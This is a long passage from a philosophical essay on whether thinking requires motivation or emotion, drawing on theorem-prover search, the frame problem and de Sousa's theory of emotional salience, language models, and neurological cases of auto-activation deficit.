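A network trained on one collection generally did worse on the others than Vampire's standard rule. Chvalovský and colleagues suspect that the networks mostly learned to handle the way each collection's problems are written, rather than how to search for proofs in general. A single network trained on all four collections for 17 days did almost as well on each as the specialised networks. Good selection therefore depended on training on similar problems, which the rules of inference do not provide.

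### Three ways for a proof search to end

*Interactive Visualization of Saturation Attempts in Vampire* (2020) lists three ways the prover's main search can end. It may find a contradiction, as it did with the bus. It may run out of new clauses without finding one. Or it may hit a limit on time or memory, which leaves open whether the conclusion follows.

The second ending occurs if you delete the first clause, which says that it is Sunday. The prover derives a few more clauses, including "It isn't Sunday", and then has nothing left to combine. The conclusion doesn't follow, because if today were Tuesday there might be a train. The manual for Prover9 (2009), another prover, describes this outcome with the phrase "ran out of things to do". The program still needs an instruction to halt when the list is empty, although one might say that the logic itself ends the search in such a case.

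A simple prover reaches the third ending if someone gives it the clauses "Today is Sunday" and "A week after any Sunday is another Sunday" and asks it to prove that the library is closed. It derives that next Sunday is a Sunday, that the one after that is too, and so on. It never reaches a contradiction or runs out of clauses. Only an outside limit will stop it, and someone has to choose that limit. Prover9 has no time limit by default, though it limits memory. Another prover, SPASS, "may run forever" under its default setting, according to its documentation.

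On some kinds of problem, a theorem prover rarely runs out of clauses to derive. *Experimental Results for Vampire on the Equational Theories Project* (2025) describes using the prover Vampire on about 22 million questions of whether one algebraic law implies another. A quick search for counterexamples refuted most of the false implications. Of the 17,144 that remained, Vampire ran out of clauses on only 814, and further searches for counterexamples settled the rest.

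For first-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some" that these provers use, no general test can determine in advance whether a search will end. Suppose we had such a test for a prover that has no time or memory limit, gets round to every clause, and can derive a contradiction whenever the clauses imply one. If the test showed that the search would never end, we would know that the conclusion didn't follow, since otherwise the prover would eventually find a contradiction and stop. If it showed that the search would end, we could run the search and see whether it found a contradiction. Either way we would find out whether the conclusion followed. But Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no mechanical method can do this for every set of premises and every conclusion, which is what logicians mean when they call first-order logic undecidable.

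A common modern proof starts by supposing that some program could determine whether any given program will eventually halt. We could then write a second program that applies this check to itself, runs forever if the result is that it halts, and halts if the result is that it runs forever. The result would be wrong either way, so no such check is possible. Logicians can also describe any program in first-order premises from which a certain conclusion follows exactly when the program halts. A general method for deciding whether a conclusion follows from first-order premises would therefore also decide whether any program halts, so no such method exists.

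Some searches are still predictable. The four clauses about the bus contain no "any" or "every", so they can yield only finitely many different clauses and the search must end. The search about Sundays will clearly go on forever. In general, though, a search that has run for an hour without finding a contradiction may still be about to find one. How long to wait depends on how valuable the answer is and how much harm the delay does, and working that out takes time too.

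Undecidability makes the problem of stopping worse, but the argument about purely inferential systems doesn't depend on it. Even if we knew a search would end after nine hundred years, it wouldn't follow that we should let it finish.

### Does the missing ingredient have to be a motive?

The theorem prover supports the argument's conclusion but also makes that conclusion look rather modest, because the prover starts inferring, selects which inferences to make, and stops without obviously wanting anything.

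A keystroke started it, which is a cause but not a motive. Causes can start human inferences in the same way. If the woman overheard someone mention the coast, she might think of the trains and the bus together and conclude that nobody could leave after six. Without such a prompt, a person can see the word "aqueduct", know that "aqua" is Latin for water, and never notice the connection. One of Yudkowsky's readers gives this example and suggests that people often fail to infer things because they never have the relevant facts in mind at the same time. Something has to bring the facts together, but it could be an overheard remark rather than a motive.

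The prover chose its next clause by a control rule. The rule about light clauses ranks clauses, but it doesn't rank a world with a proof above a world without one. Vampire's neural networks are a harder case, because their training rewarded choices that had led to proofs. But once trained, the network only scores clauses. If its scores turn out to be useless, it doesn't look for another way to get a proof, whereas the cook would look for another way to save her custard if the timer broke.

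A defender of Hume can reply that these rules still depend on desire, because people wrote them to get proofs and the user wanted an answer. This is true of provers, but it concerns where the rules came from, and the original question was whether a system needs a motive in order to think. A kitchen timer also exists because people wanted something, yet it needs no desire of its own to ring after forty minutes. Nor is it obvious that every rule must come from someone's desire, since natural selection, which has no desires, could have given animals habits of attention.

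Perhaps logic alone could trigger reasoning. Suppose a system finds that it believes both that a train is running and that no train is running. At least one of these beliefs is false, which looks like a reason to reconsider, and that reason comes from the beliefs themselves. Harman allows that if logic has a special role in reasoning, it may be through inconsistency.

But he thinks the rule against inconsistency has exceptions. Someone who can't see how to resolve a contradiction, or doesn't have time to, should sometimes live with it and keep it from affecting other beliefs. He thinks most ordinary people should treat many philosophical paradoxes this way. And a sensible person who knows that she makes mistakes should believe that at least one of her beliefs is false, although her beliefs then can't all be true. So people don't always need to investigate a contradiction, just as they don't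 always need to infer what their beliefs imply.

A system can't react to a contradiction until it has found it, which may require combining two beliefs or deriving further consequences. The contradiction could then prompt a second inquiry, but it wouldn't explain the thinking that uncovered it. The response to a contradiction also depends on the system. A theorem prover stops when it reaches one because that completes the proof, while a detective who finds one between two witnesses' accounts investigates further.

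### Is thinking something people do?

Hume's argument was about the will, so it applies to thinking only as far as thinking is something people do. In *Mental Ballistics* (2003), Galen Strawson argued that very little thinking is something people do. They can set their minds to a problem, concentrate, and bring their attention back when it wanders. After that, he thinks, they can only wait for something to occur to them. The title compares thoughts to projectiles, which nobody controls after launch.

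Seli (2017), in *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity*, contrasts Strawson's view with that of Christopher Peacocke, who counts judging, deciding, calculating, reasoning and trying as actions. Of these, Strawson would count only trying. Some of his examples are thoughts nobody would call deliberate, such as when he wants coffee and finds himself wondering where the filter papers are. But he considers deliberate reasoning passive too. When he sets his mind to deciding what to do, what follows still feels to him like waiting.

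Seli doubts that this feeling is good evidence, because beliefs about agency can affect how much control people feel they have. In one experiment, a participant and an accomplice of the experimenters moved a cursor together, and the accomplice sometimes forced it to stop on a picture. Participants rated these stops as more intentional if they had just heard the picture's name through headphones. In another experiment, people who had read essays against free will showed less of an effect that psychologists associate with feeling in control. Seli concludes that Strawson's experience may be shaped by his theory. These experiments involved bodily movements, as Seli acknowledges for the second, so they provide little direct evidence about thinking. They also count against arguments from a *strong* feeling of control over one's own thoughts.

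Seli has a better objection. Strawson denies that a judgment is an action because people bring it about only indirectly, by doing something else first, but that standard is too strict. A bowler has no control over the ball once she lets go, yet if it knocks down the pins, knocking them down is something she did.

The comparison fails in one respect. Unlike the bowler, who can aim at the pins because she can see them, the woman in the chair can't set out to think that nobody can leave after six, because to form that intention she would already have to have the thought. She can only intend to find out *whether* anyone can leave. *Mental Actions*, a review of an essay collection in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, notes a recurring theme that the usual accounts of bodily action don't carry over easily to the mind, and this difference may be part of the reason.

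The disagreement between Strawson and Peacocke doesn't matter very much to whether thinking needs motivation. Both agree that people can deliberately set themselves to think about something, and Hume's argument applies there. If Strawson is right that the conclusions then arrive by themselves, they need no motive of their own. Hume already thought this about belief. On Peacocke's view, the will does more once the thinking has started, so more of the thinking needs a motive to explain it.

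Beginning to think may be an action, but Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder argued in 2012 that people can't always decide to do it. Deliberation is voluntary, and people do voluntary things for reasons. If doing something for a reason always required deliberating about it first, a man could not deliberate about which flat to rent until he had deliberated about whether to do that, and about whether to deliberate about that, and so on. He would never get as far as the flats. Arpaly and Schroeder conclude that people must be able to think and act for reasons through processes that are neither deliberate nor voluntary. In their view, these processes are everywhere, and deliberation is a useful tool that depends on them.

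The regress resembles Carroll's, but it leads to a stronger conclusion. To answer the Tortoise, it is enough that something makes him infer. Arpaly and Schroeder need processes that let people think *for a reason*. A passing removal van might make a man think about flats without giving him a reason to. If his lease is about to run out, he has a reason, and he can respond to it without first debating whether to. He may well respond because he doesn't want to be homeless, but the regress doesn't prove it. The regress rules out an endless series of deliberations but leaves open whether the process that comes first is a desire.

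So the argument about purely inferential systems shows that thinking needs something besides inference, but not that it needs a desire. Suppose that every morning at eight, out of habit, the woman takes the facts she has read in the order she read them, tries combining each with the earlier ones, and stops at noon. She would start, select and stop without wanting anything. But she has read a whole library, and it might take her years to reach the Sunday trains and the six o'clock bus. The relevance problem is whether any such rule could bring the right facts together before the bus leaves, and it is a stronger argument for giving emotion a role in thinking.

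## De Sousa on emotion and the choice of what to consider

People can find the facts they need without working through everything they know. Someone who wants to get to the coast thinks of trains and buses almost at once, without considering the boiling point of mercury. Ronald de Sousa, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, proposed in *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987) that people can do this because they have emotions. He offered this as an answer to the "frame problem", a term he took from artificial intelligence, where it originally had a much narrower meaning.

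### From painted chairs to Dennett's robots

In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, two early AI researchers, were trying to get computers to reason about actions in formal logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates their difficulty with two rules: painting an object a colour gives it that colour, and moving an object to a place puts it there. Suppose you paint a chair blue and then move it to the garden. The chair is now blue and in the garden, but a computer can derive from the two rules only that it is in the garden, because they don't rule out that moving a chair changes its colour.

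You could add rules, called frame axioms, stating that moving things doesn't change their colour and painting them doesn't change their position. But you would need roughly as many rules as the number of actions times the number of properties. A hundred actions and five hundred properties would require nearly fifty thousand rules about what stays the same.

The researchers wanted a single rule that things stay as they are unless there is evidence that they have changed. The rule has endless exceptions. For example, moving a chair into a vat of paint also changes its color. Classical logic can't express such a rule, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion, so researchers developed logics in which new premises can cancel old conclusions. Some of these logics failed on the "Yale shooting problem", which Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott described in 1987. In the problem, someone loads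 a gun, waits, and fires it at a man. The logics couldn't rule out that the gun unloaded itself during the wait and the man survived. Researchers have since found several adequate solutions, and the technical problem is more or less solved.

Philosophers then used the name for a harder problem. Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* introduces it with a story about three robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knew this but hadn't worked out that pulling the wagon would bring the bomb out along with the battery.

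The designers therefore build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. It has just proved that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and is starting a proof about how often the wheels will turn, when the bomb explodes. Their third robot, R2D1, labels implications as relevant or irrelevant so that it can ignore the irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room, and when the designers shout at it to do something, it replies that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications, and the bomb goes off.

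R2D1 has to consider each thing before it can ignore it, but people don't seem to. Dennett's example is making a turkey sandwich at midnight and pouring a beer. This depends on a huge number of facts, such as that beer in the glass is no longer in the bottle and that mayonnaise doesn't dissolve knives. He doesn't go through these facts, but his behaviour is still sensitive to what he knows. If someone had told him that the turkey was poisoned or the plate was dirty, he would have acted differently.

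Dennett thinks Hume missed this problem. If a child gets a spanking whenever she reaches for the cookies, Hume would say that the idea of taking a cookie comes to lead to the idea of pain by habit, so she stops reaching for them. But people acquire a great many such habits over time, and Hume doesn't explain how the useful ones operate at the right moment. Hume's traveller at the river associates water with drowning, but presumably also with washing, fishing and thirst.

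Jerry Fodor, another philosopher of mind, called the frame problem "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a robot that takes a cup out of a cupboard. The robot has to update its record of where the cup is. If there was a spoon in the cup, the spoon has moved too, but the teapot hasn't. The robot can safely assume that everything else is unchanged only once it has found everything that did change, and it is hard to see how it could know when it has found everything.

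To check only what is relevant, the robot would have to know what it is doing, because relevance depends on the task. It matters that the robot can now fill the cup if it is making tea, and that the shelf under the cup is now bare if it is cleaning the cupboard. So the robot has to recognise its situation to know which features matter, but it can't recognise its situation without already knowing that. Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI, warned that this leads to a regress, in which the robot can recognise each context only by means of a broader one. Faster searching wouldn't help, because someone still has to decide what to search for. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but only after someone has decided to look for them.

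### What de Sousa proposed

De Sousa described the problem as a paradox. In a passage that Seager quotes in *Frame Problems, Emotions and Axiological Projectivism*, he says that people need to ignore most of the inferences they could draw, but would apparently have to examine all of them to know which to ignore. The same is true of facts, because you can't find out by reasoning that a fact is irrelevant without first calling it to mind, which already takes the effort you wanted to save.

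De Sousa wrote in 1987 that "no logic determines salience." He imagined a thinker much like the woman in the chair, with logic, the ability to learn from experience, and more than encyclopaedic knowledge. He argued that this thinker would still have no way to use just the knowledge she needed. Majeed, in *What Can Information Encapsulation Tell Us About Emotional Rationality?*, finds three possible reasons for this. Checking every fact would be too much work, it would take too long in an emergency such as meeting a mugger, and if the possible inferences are infinite, nobody could check them all at any speed.

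According to de Sousa, emotions "spare us the paralysis potentially induced by this predicament" by controlling what stands out in people's perception and thought. For a while, they "mimic the information encapsulation of perception". Encapsulation is Fodor's term for processing that is sealed off from a person's beliefs and other knowledge. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equally long lines look unequal because the arrowheads on their ends point in different directions, and they still look unequal after you measure them. De Sousa thought that strong emotion similarly seals people off, temporarily, from some of what they know.

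De Sousa chose the word "mimic" because he didn't think emotions were permanently sealed off. In an interview, *Are Our Emotions True Cognitions?* (Dąbrowski and de Sousa, 2015), he explains that the senses always remain separate from one another, but that once an emotion has subsided, people can see other points of view if they are willing to.

Suppose a woman is walking along a mountain path, going over a quarrel with her sister and wondering whether the purple flowers are saxifrage. The path crosses a steep slope of loose slate. A stone slides out from under her boot and over the edge, and she is suddenly afraid. Most of what she knows no longer comes to mind, though she hasn't forgotten it.

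| | What she considers | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | The slate is wet. There is a drop on her left and a ledge on her right. | The slate is hundreds of millions of years old. Her sister hasn't apologised. Her train leaves at six. |
| Inferences | If the next stone slides too, she may go with it. | There is now one stone fewer on the path. If she misses the train, she will miss dinner. |
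| Options | Turn back, crawl, or step onto the ledge. | Photograph the flowers, eat lunch, or hurry. |

De Sousa held that an emotion limits the information people take into account, the inferences they draw, and the options they choose among. The age of the slate doesn't occur to the walker, whereas R2D1 would consider it and then dismiss it. She still needs to reason, because she can't tell from her fear whether the ledge will hold her weight. Her fear may also keep her from thinking of something useful, such as the easier path she passed ten minutes ago. De Sousa accepted this, and compared the effect of emotions to that of blinders, which can make people miss what matters most.

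De Sousa attributes the fact that the walker's fear makes the drop salient, and not the age of the slate, partly to evolution and partly to childhood. He thinks people are born with some basic emotional responses and learn early in life what these are for through "paradigm scenarios". These are typical situations that teach a child what to feel and how to respond, such as a parent shouting as a toddler nears the top of the stairs. Art, literature and reflection can later modify what people have learned. In another interview, which has the same main title as his book *The Rationality of Emotion* (de Sousa and Price, 2018), he says that emotions direct attention to factors that people have "learned" are most likely to matter, both as individuals and as a species.

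### Passion sets the agenda

Hume thought that passion sets people's goals, and he assumed that a farmer who cares about his hay will look at the right things. Dennett's robot R1D1 casts doubt on this assumption, because it had the goal of saving its battery but spent its last moments proving things about the walls. A goal determines which facts are relevant, but the thinker still has to find them among all the others.

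De Sousa told Dąbrowski that emotions set people's goals, or at least constrain them, and also narrow the range of things people consider when looking for an answer. In the later interview he says that emotions control the salience of lines of inquiry, among other things. So passion helps determine what people think about as well as their goals. Hume came close to this when he said that the importance of a truth mainly serves to fix people's attention. But he was explaining why people stick with a problem, while de Sousa wants to explain why a few of the things they know come to mind at all.

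This makes reason more dependent on passion than it was for Hume. Once Hume's farmer wants to save his hay, he can reason about how to do it without further help from passion. On de Sousa's view, the farmer also needs an emotion to keep him from considering irrelevant facts.

It also makes the claim easier to attack. Hume needed only a passion, which could be a calm desire that nobody feels. De Sousa's hypothesis is about emotions, so one might expect a person who feels little to have trouble noticing what matters. But a cook who has made hundreds of custards feels almost nothing about the next one, and she still notices the smell of scorched milk before an anxious beginner does. De Sousa could say that she acquired her habits of attention years ago, when burning a custard still upset her. That may be true, but then emotion trained her attention and no longer has to direct it.

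### Is it really the frame problem?

The philosopher Dylan Evans liked de Sousa's idea, but argued in 2002 that the frame problem was a distraction. People use that name for many different problems, so a claim that emotions solve it is hard to assess. Evans preferred to discuss the "search problem" of when to stop listing the possible consequences of an action. He called his version of de Sousa's view the search hypothesis of emotion.

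Ransom, in *Why Emotions Do Not Solve the Frame Problem*, explains the search problem with a tree. The first branches are the things you could do, the next are the possible results of each, and later branches are the results of those results. If there are ten branches at every point, the fifth level has a hundred thousand. Nobody can follow them all, so a thinker needs a strategy for choosing which branch to explore next and a test for deciding when an option is good enough, or bad enough to drop. Evans held that emotions provide both. If the walker imagines jumping down to a lower path and feels dread, she drops that option without working out which bones she would break.

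Dread can work as a test here, but it is less clear how an emotion could provide the strategy. Ransom suggests that people might explore the most emotionally striking option first. That works if they already have feelings about the options themselves, perhaps from trying them before. Otherwise, they would have to consider the consequences of each option to find out how they feel about it, and the emotion was supposed to shorten that search.

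Hanoch (2005), in *One theory to fit them all*, accepts Evans's basic analysis but asks whether a single search theory is enough, and whether Evans should have called it a hypothesis about *feeling* rather than emotion. Both questions are reasonable. Fear seems to narrow a search, but a cheerful mood might well widen one, so a theory that fits fear may not fit every emotion. Hunger and tiredness also affect what people look for and when they stop looking, though most people wouldn't call them emotions. Evans can partly answer the first question, because he meant the hypothesis to describe what emotions typically do, not to define them.

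The search problem is easier to state precisely than the frame problem, but it is narrower because it concerns only the consequences of actions. The woman in the chair isn't choosing what to do. If she never considers the Sunday trains and the six o'clock bus together, she has failed to select facts rather than to cut off a list of consequences. De Sousa's paradox applies to her but Evans's problem doesn't, so Evans's version leaves out much of what matters to whether thinking needs passion.

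### Quick, sealed off and sometimes wrong

De Sousa hypothesizes that emotions control salience, and that they do so by imitating the sealed-off processing of perception. Majeed accepts that emotions control salience but denies that sealed-off processing makes this possible. Emotions feel good or bad, and they present their objects as good or bad. People are drawn to what seems good or bad and neglect the rest. This can happen whether or not the emotion takes account of what the person believes. A man who reads that his bank is failing may become afraid because of what he knows about banks, and his fear will still make his savings salient.

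In any case, sealing doesn't pick out what is relevant. A sealed-off system ignores a person's background knowledge, but it doesn't limit what comes in through the senses or mark some of it as more important. Sealing can also exclude information the system needs. Majeed points out that Dennett's robot would need background knowledge to escape the bomb, such as where the exits are and that bombs are hard to defuse.

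Majeed thinks sealing is still useful, because it makes some responses faster and keeps a person's beliefs from overriding them. His example is a woman who believes that a good life consists in appreciating beauty wherever possible. As she walks down a dark alley, she is inclined to admire the yellow light of a streetlamp on the wet pavement. Then she hears a noise she doesn't recognise. If her fear is sealed off from her belief about beauty, she will attend to the noise anyway.

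This improves on de Sousa's version because it still explains why the walker can't simply decide to look at the flowers, but doesn't require every emotion to be unaffected by what people know. The same mechanism can also do harm. Majeed describes someone whose upbringing has made them jealous at the slightest hint of infidelity. If the jealousy is unaffected by what they know, they can't reason themselves out of it, even when it is ruining their relationships.

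Jones (2006), in *Quick and Smart?*, takes this worry further. She describes a growing consensus that finite creatures need emotions to cope with risk, poor information and limited attention, though an infinite mind without a body might do well without them. But many defenders of this consensus think that emotions come from specialised mechanisms, or modules, that evolved to respond quickly to certain triggers and ignore everything else. Jones argues that this should make us pessimistic about how much emotions help people now. A mechanism that evolved to detect snakes won't be much use in an office. And the smell of perfume or a partner coming home late makes a person jealous only if they see it as a sign of an affair, which takes a lot of social knowledge. It therefore seems that emotions can respond quickly or draw on this kind of knowledge, but not both.

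In a second paper, *Does Modularity Undermine the Pro-Emotion Consensus?*, Majeed replies that a process can be sealed off at any given moment and still learn over time. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Kim Sterelny. You interpret a sentence with the words you already know, without looking up new ones halfway through, but your vocabulary grows over the years. Fear could work the same way. People didn't evolve to fear telephones, but they learn to feel anxious when the phone rings late at night, and they feel it before they have had time to think.

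The reply shows that emotions can be both quick and educated, but not that they are educated well. One of Majeed's own examples of a learned response is the fear that some Americans have of black people, which directs attention quickly but to the wrong things. De Sousa's hypothesis survives this, because he never said that emotions always select the right things. But it can explain people's success in finding what is relevant only if their emotions are right fairly often, and his appeal to evolution and upbringing doesn't establish how often they are. Juliette Vazard goes further and denies that the function of emotions is to track what is salient. If she is right, emotions may still affect what people notice, but missing the most important feature of a situation would not be a fault in an emotion, and de Sousa's claim about the biological purpose of emotions would be wrong.

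### Does the fear or the danger come first?

Ransom's main objection, which is more basic than the ones about speed, is that emotions can't help you work out what situation you are in. Following the philosopher Michael Wheeler, she separates this problem from that of deciding what to consider once you know, which she says emotions may help with. Her reason is that the same thing can call for different emotions in different situations. A knife is a useful tool when you are making dinner and a threat when a stranger is holding it. The prospect of an exam feels different depending on whether you have studied. Darwin observed that soup in a man's beard is disgusting, although neither soup nor beards disgust us by themselves. In each case, a person has to understand the situation before the appropriate emotion can arise, so the emotion can't be the source of that understanding.

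One could reply that some things are frightening in any situation. A rabbit runs from a diving hawk, whatever it was doing before. Ransom answers that few things are like this for human beings, and that running from a hawk is closer to a reflex than to the flexible intelligence the frame problem is about.

A similar worry is that de Sousa's explanation is circular. He says that emotions determine what is salient, but something must already be salient to cause the emotion. In Seager's example, a man who cleaned petrol tankers was filling one with water to force out the flammable vapour. He came back to check the water level, found it too dark to see, and lit a cigarette lighter. He failed to make the easy inference that the flame could ignite the vapour. De Sousa might say that fear would have reminded him of the vapour, but it is just as natural to say that remembering the vapour would have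 frightened him.

The circle disappears if we look at the order of events. The walker notices the sliding stone because sudden movement underfoot catches anyone's attention. She becomes afraid, and her fear makes her notice the drop and the wet slate. What she notices may then frighten her more or calm her down. Each step depends only on earlier ones. But this means that something other than emotion made the first selection, and the man at the tanker had no similar sudden movement to alert him.

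A similar answer partly meets Ransom's objection. People may learn emotional responses to whole situations, so that they fear a stranger holding a knife but not a cook holding one. But they still need to perceive the difference between the stranger and the cook, and it isn't clear that emotion helps them do that.

Ransom also doubts that emotions alone determine what people consider once they know what situation they are in. The reason most people don't consider taking a private helicopter to work is that they don't have one, not that they would dislike it. People feel no emotion about many decisions even though they care about the outcome. The neurologist Antonio Damasio's patients, whose brain damage seems to deprive them of emotional guidance in their own lives, can still solve practical and theoretical problems in the laboratory. She concludes that emotions are at most one kind of shortcut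 among several.

Her point about theoretical problems matters most here, because the walker's fear serves a practical purpose and much inquiry doesn't. De Sousa can appeal to epistemic emotions, such as interest, doubt and the feeling of certainty. A bookkeeper who vaguely feels that a total is wrong will go back over the column. But the feeling may not help her choose which figure to check, and knowing that people often swap two digits may help more.

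### Relevance without emotion

In *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, Sperber and Wilson (1996) explain, without mentioning emotion, how people find what is relevant. They begin by rejecting Fodor's assumption that a rational thinker uses all the relevant evidence available. Suppose you are cooking for your grandmother. You decide on osso buco because she likes Italian food, raves about a restaurant that specialises in it, and has complained that you always give her kedgeree. You know much more about her tastes, and perhaps she once said that good veal can't be found any more, but you didn't think of it. That doesn't make you irrational, since nobody considers everything.

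In their theory, information is more relevant the more it changes your beliefs and the less effort it takes to process. If you have a lottery ticket, learning that you have won $500 is more relevant than learning that you have won either $10, $500 or $1,000, because it is more informative. It is also more relevant than learning that either you haven't won $500 or the square root of 2207 isn't 49, but not both. You could work out from this that you have won $500, but it would take more effort.

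Anyone who tried to calculate the relevance of everything in advance would end up like R2D1. Sperber and Wilson suggest that people start with whatever is easiest to notice and remember. This works because evolution and learning have made important things easy to notice. People notice sudden noises more readily than constant ones, and their own children more readily than other people's. Seeing a snake makes them think of what they know about snakes.

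Sperber and Wilson answer Hamlet's problem by saying that people usually have several lines of thought competing for their attention. People continue with one while it is changing their beliefs more and more, and drop it when the changes dwindle and another looks more promising. They only need to sense whether things are getting better or worse, without measuring anything, as a climber in fog can keep going uphill without seeing the summit. Sperber and Wilson admit that people using this method would sometimes abandon a line of thought just before it led to a great discovery.

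Sperber and Wilson also answer a puzzle of Fodor's. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is on. If you learn that someone has switched on Fodor's fridge, you can infer that every particle in the universe has become a fridgeon. The puzzle is why nobody bothers to draw such inferences, since they yield an enormous number of new beliefs for very little effort. Sperber and Wilson reply that nothing further follows from these beliefs. If you learn that some food is in the fridge, by contrast, you can infer that it will keep longer and taste different, and these facts have further consequences.

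This is a serious rival to de Sousa's hypothesis, because it explains both selecting and stopping without any felt emotion. But a change in beliefs can't be the only thing that makes something worth thinking about. Suppose the walker is a geologist. The slate under her boots could easily lead her to a long chain of interesting conclusions about ancient seas, but the sliding stone deserves her attention more because it could kill her. Sperber and Wilson rely on evolved habits of attention to reflect such stakes. Those habits may work without any feeling at the time, but it looks very much as if parents pay attention to their own children because they care about them.

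### What language models add

Seager, writing soon after the language model GPT-3 appeared in 2020, thought that AI was still far from a general solution. GPT-3 could solve *x* + 4 = 10 but answered 50000 when given *x* + 40000 = 100000. It also named Queen Elizabeth as president of the United States in 1600, and answered that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen.

Current models no longer fail in those ways. They answer such questions easily and can find the few relevant lines in a large body of computer code. They also do well on Dennett's own test of whether behaviour changes appropriately when the facts change. If you ask one for help with a midnight snack and mention that the turkey has been out of the fridge since yesterday, it will tell you to throw the turkey away, without bringing up irrelevant facts.

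Language models do this without checking facts one by one. In the standard design, the model gives every earlier word in the conversation a numerical weight each time it produces a new word, then combines information from those words in proportion to their weights. What it learned in training is spread over billions of numbers rather than kept as a list of sentences to search, and producing a word takes about the same amount of calculation however many facts those numbers encode. Dennett's robots got stuck because they stored facts as separate sentences and reasoned about each in turn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that much of the frame problem's philosophical importance comes from the assumption that minds work in roughly this way, although some philosophers think the problem also arises for neural networks.

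This counts against the strong claim that only emotion can solve the relevance problem, unless language models have emotions. Emotion could still be what solves it in people. In one respect this supports de Sousa, because training does most of the models' sorting in advance, as evolution and childhood do for the walker.

A defender of de Sousa can say that language models get their sense of relevance from people. The models learn by predicting text that people wrote. Recipe writers warn about spoiled meat because people fear illness, and they leave out the colour of the kitchen walls because nobody cares about it. Developers then train the models further, partly on people's judgments of which answers are helpful. So human fears and interests shaped both the text the models learned from and the answers their training rewarded.

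Predicting the next word doesn't by itself favour relevance. A model that learned only from the output of a badly designed theorem prover would become good at predicting sentences like "The trains don't run on Sundays, or whales are fish." Language models learn about relevance from their training text, because the people who wrote it had selected what to say.

But this reply, like the similar one about theorem provers and kitchen timers, is about where the ability came from. It doesn't show that a model needs an emotion while answering, or that only creatures with emotions could have provided the training. AlphaZero, a program Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned which moves were worth considering in chess and Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. Its designers gave it the rules and a score for winning, drawing or losing. That score ranks outcomes, so it resembles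 a motivational state more than a control rule, but it isn't a feeling. Learning what is relevant is much easier in chess than in ordinary life, since nothing outside the board can matter. Still, the example suggests that such learning requires some ranking of outcomes as better or worse, and that the ranking need not be an emotion.

We can't tell from this how people choose what to consider. If de Sousa is right that they rely on emotion, damage to a person's emotions should also damage their ability to make that choice. Neurologists have studied patients in whom this can be checked.

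## Patients who do not start thinking and patients who cannot stop

Damage to the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help start and regulate movement, occasionally leaves people apparently not thinking, although they still can. Neurologists call this auto-activation deficit, or athymhormia. The patients aren't paralysed and can usually do what they are told, but they do very little of their own accord. Some also report that their minds are empty.

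### The professor who thought of nothing

*Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* (Habib, 2004) describes a sixty-year-old university professor who used to start work at three in the morning and loved gardening, reading and good food. Small strokes damaged the caudate nucleus, part of the basal ganglia, on both sides of his brain. Within a few weeks he had lost interest in all of this, and he hadn't recovered when his doctors last reported on him more than seven years later. His memory was intact, and he still did some teaching, which he described as routine. He went to board meetings but never spoke first.

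When the examiner said nothing, the professor sat opposite him, motionless and silent, for as long as the examiner waited. If the examiner asked a question, the professor answered briefly and well. The examiner often asked what the professor had been thinking about during the silence, and he always said he had been thinking of nothing: "no idea, no question, no thought at all". He didn't seem bored, anxious or depressed.

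The professor is about as close as a real person comes to the woman in the chair, who knows a great deal and wants nothing. He also knew a great deal and was able to reason about it, but as far as anyone could tell, he didn't.

The neurologist Dominique Laplane described the first modern cases in Paris in the early 1980s. One patient fell ill after a wasp sting and another after carbon monoxide poisoning. Ali-Chérif and colleagues in Marseille soon added three more poisoning cases, including a nineteen-year-old woman whose parents left her on a bench in a Corsican village one morning to rest. They found her in the same place after sunset. Another time she got badly sunburnt on a beach because she didn't move as the shade of her umbrella shifted. Ali-Chérif's group noticed that their patients also tended to stop partway through an activity unless someone kept encouraging them. What these patients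 lack therefore seems necessary for continuing an activity as well as starting one.

Some patients draw conclusions that don't move them to act. Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M* tells of a man who dived into his pool, took a few strokes, stopped and sank. He realised he was drowning and knew a few kicks would bring him up, but he couldn't bring himself to kick until he saw his daughter diving in to save him. The case illustrates Hume's view well, though it comes from a magazine and depends on the man's own account.

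### How much of their ability is left?

Auto-activation deficit is rare, and much of the evidence comes from reports on one or a few patients. In *The behavioural and motor consequences of focal lesions of the basal ganglia*, Bhatia and Marsden (1994) reviewed published cases and found abulia, a similar loss of initiative, in 28% of people with damage to the caudate nucleus and 10% of people with damage to the lentiform nuclei, another part of the basal ganglia. Most people with such damage therefore keep their initiative, perhaps because many have damage on only one side.

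The patients' reasoning isn't always intact either. The professor did badly on the Wisconsin card sorting test, in which people sort cards by colour, shape or number without being told which, and learn only whether each choice was right. After fifty attempts he hadn't found the first rule. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* (2019) notes that patients often have problems with planning and control, although some don't. The professor may have failed the card test because he had lost part of his ability to reason, or he may have failed it for the same reason that he sat in silence, since the test requires people to think of possible rules by themselves.

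Habib also discusses a travelling salesman of fifty-eight, whose case is better evidence that a person can have the ability to think or act without the initiative to do so. Two small strokes in the thalamus, which is connected to the basal ganglia, left him with no spontaneous thoughts that he could report. His memory and abstract reasoning were also poor at first. They gradually recovered over the next twelve months, but he still sat in an armchair all day unless someone urged him to move. If poor reasoning had caused his inertia, he should have become more active as his reasoning improved.

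Habib also warns that prompting sometimes fails. When a patient doesn't respond to a question, an observer can't tell whether the patient is unable to think about it or only unable to start thinking.

It is also hard to know what patients mean when they say they think of nothing. Healthy people report blank minds too, and according to the Paris Brain Institute, these seem to be very common after long mental effort, such as an exam, or after too little sleep. Andrillon and Demertzi (2025), in *Where is my mind*, note that researchers have defined these blanks very differently. A person who reports one may have had no thoughts, or may have had some and not noticed or remembered them.

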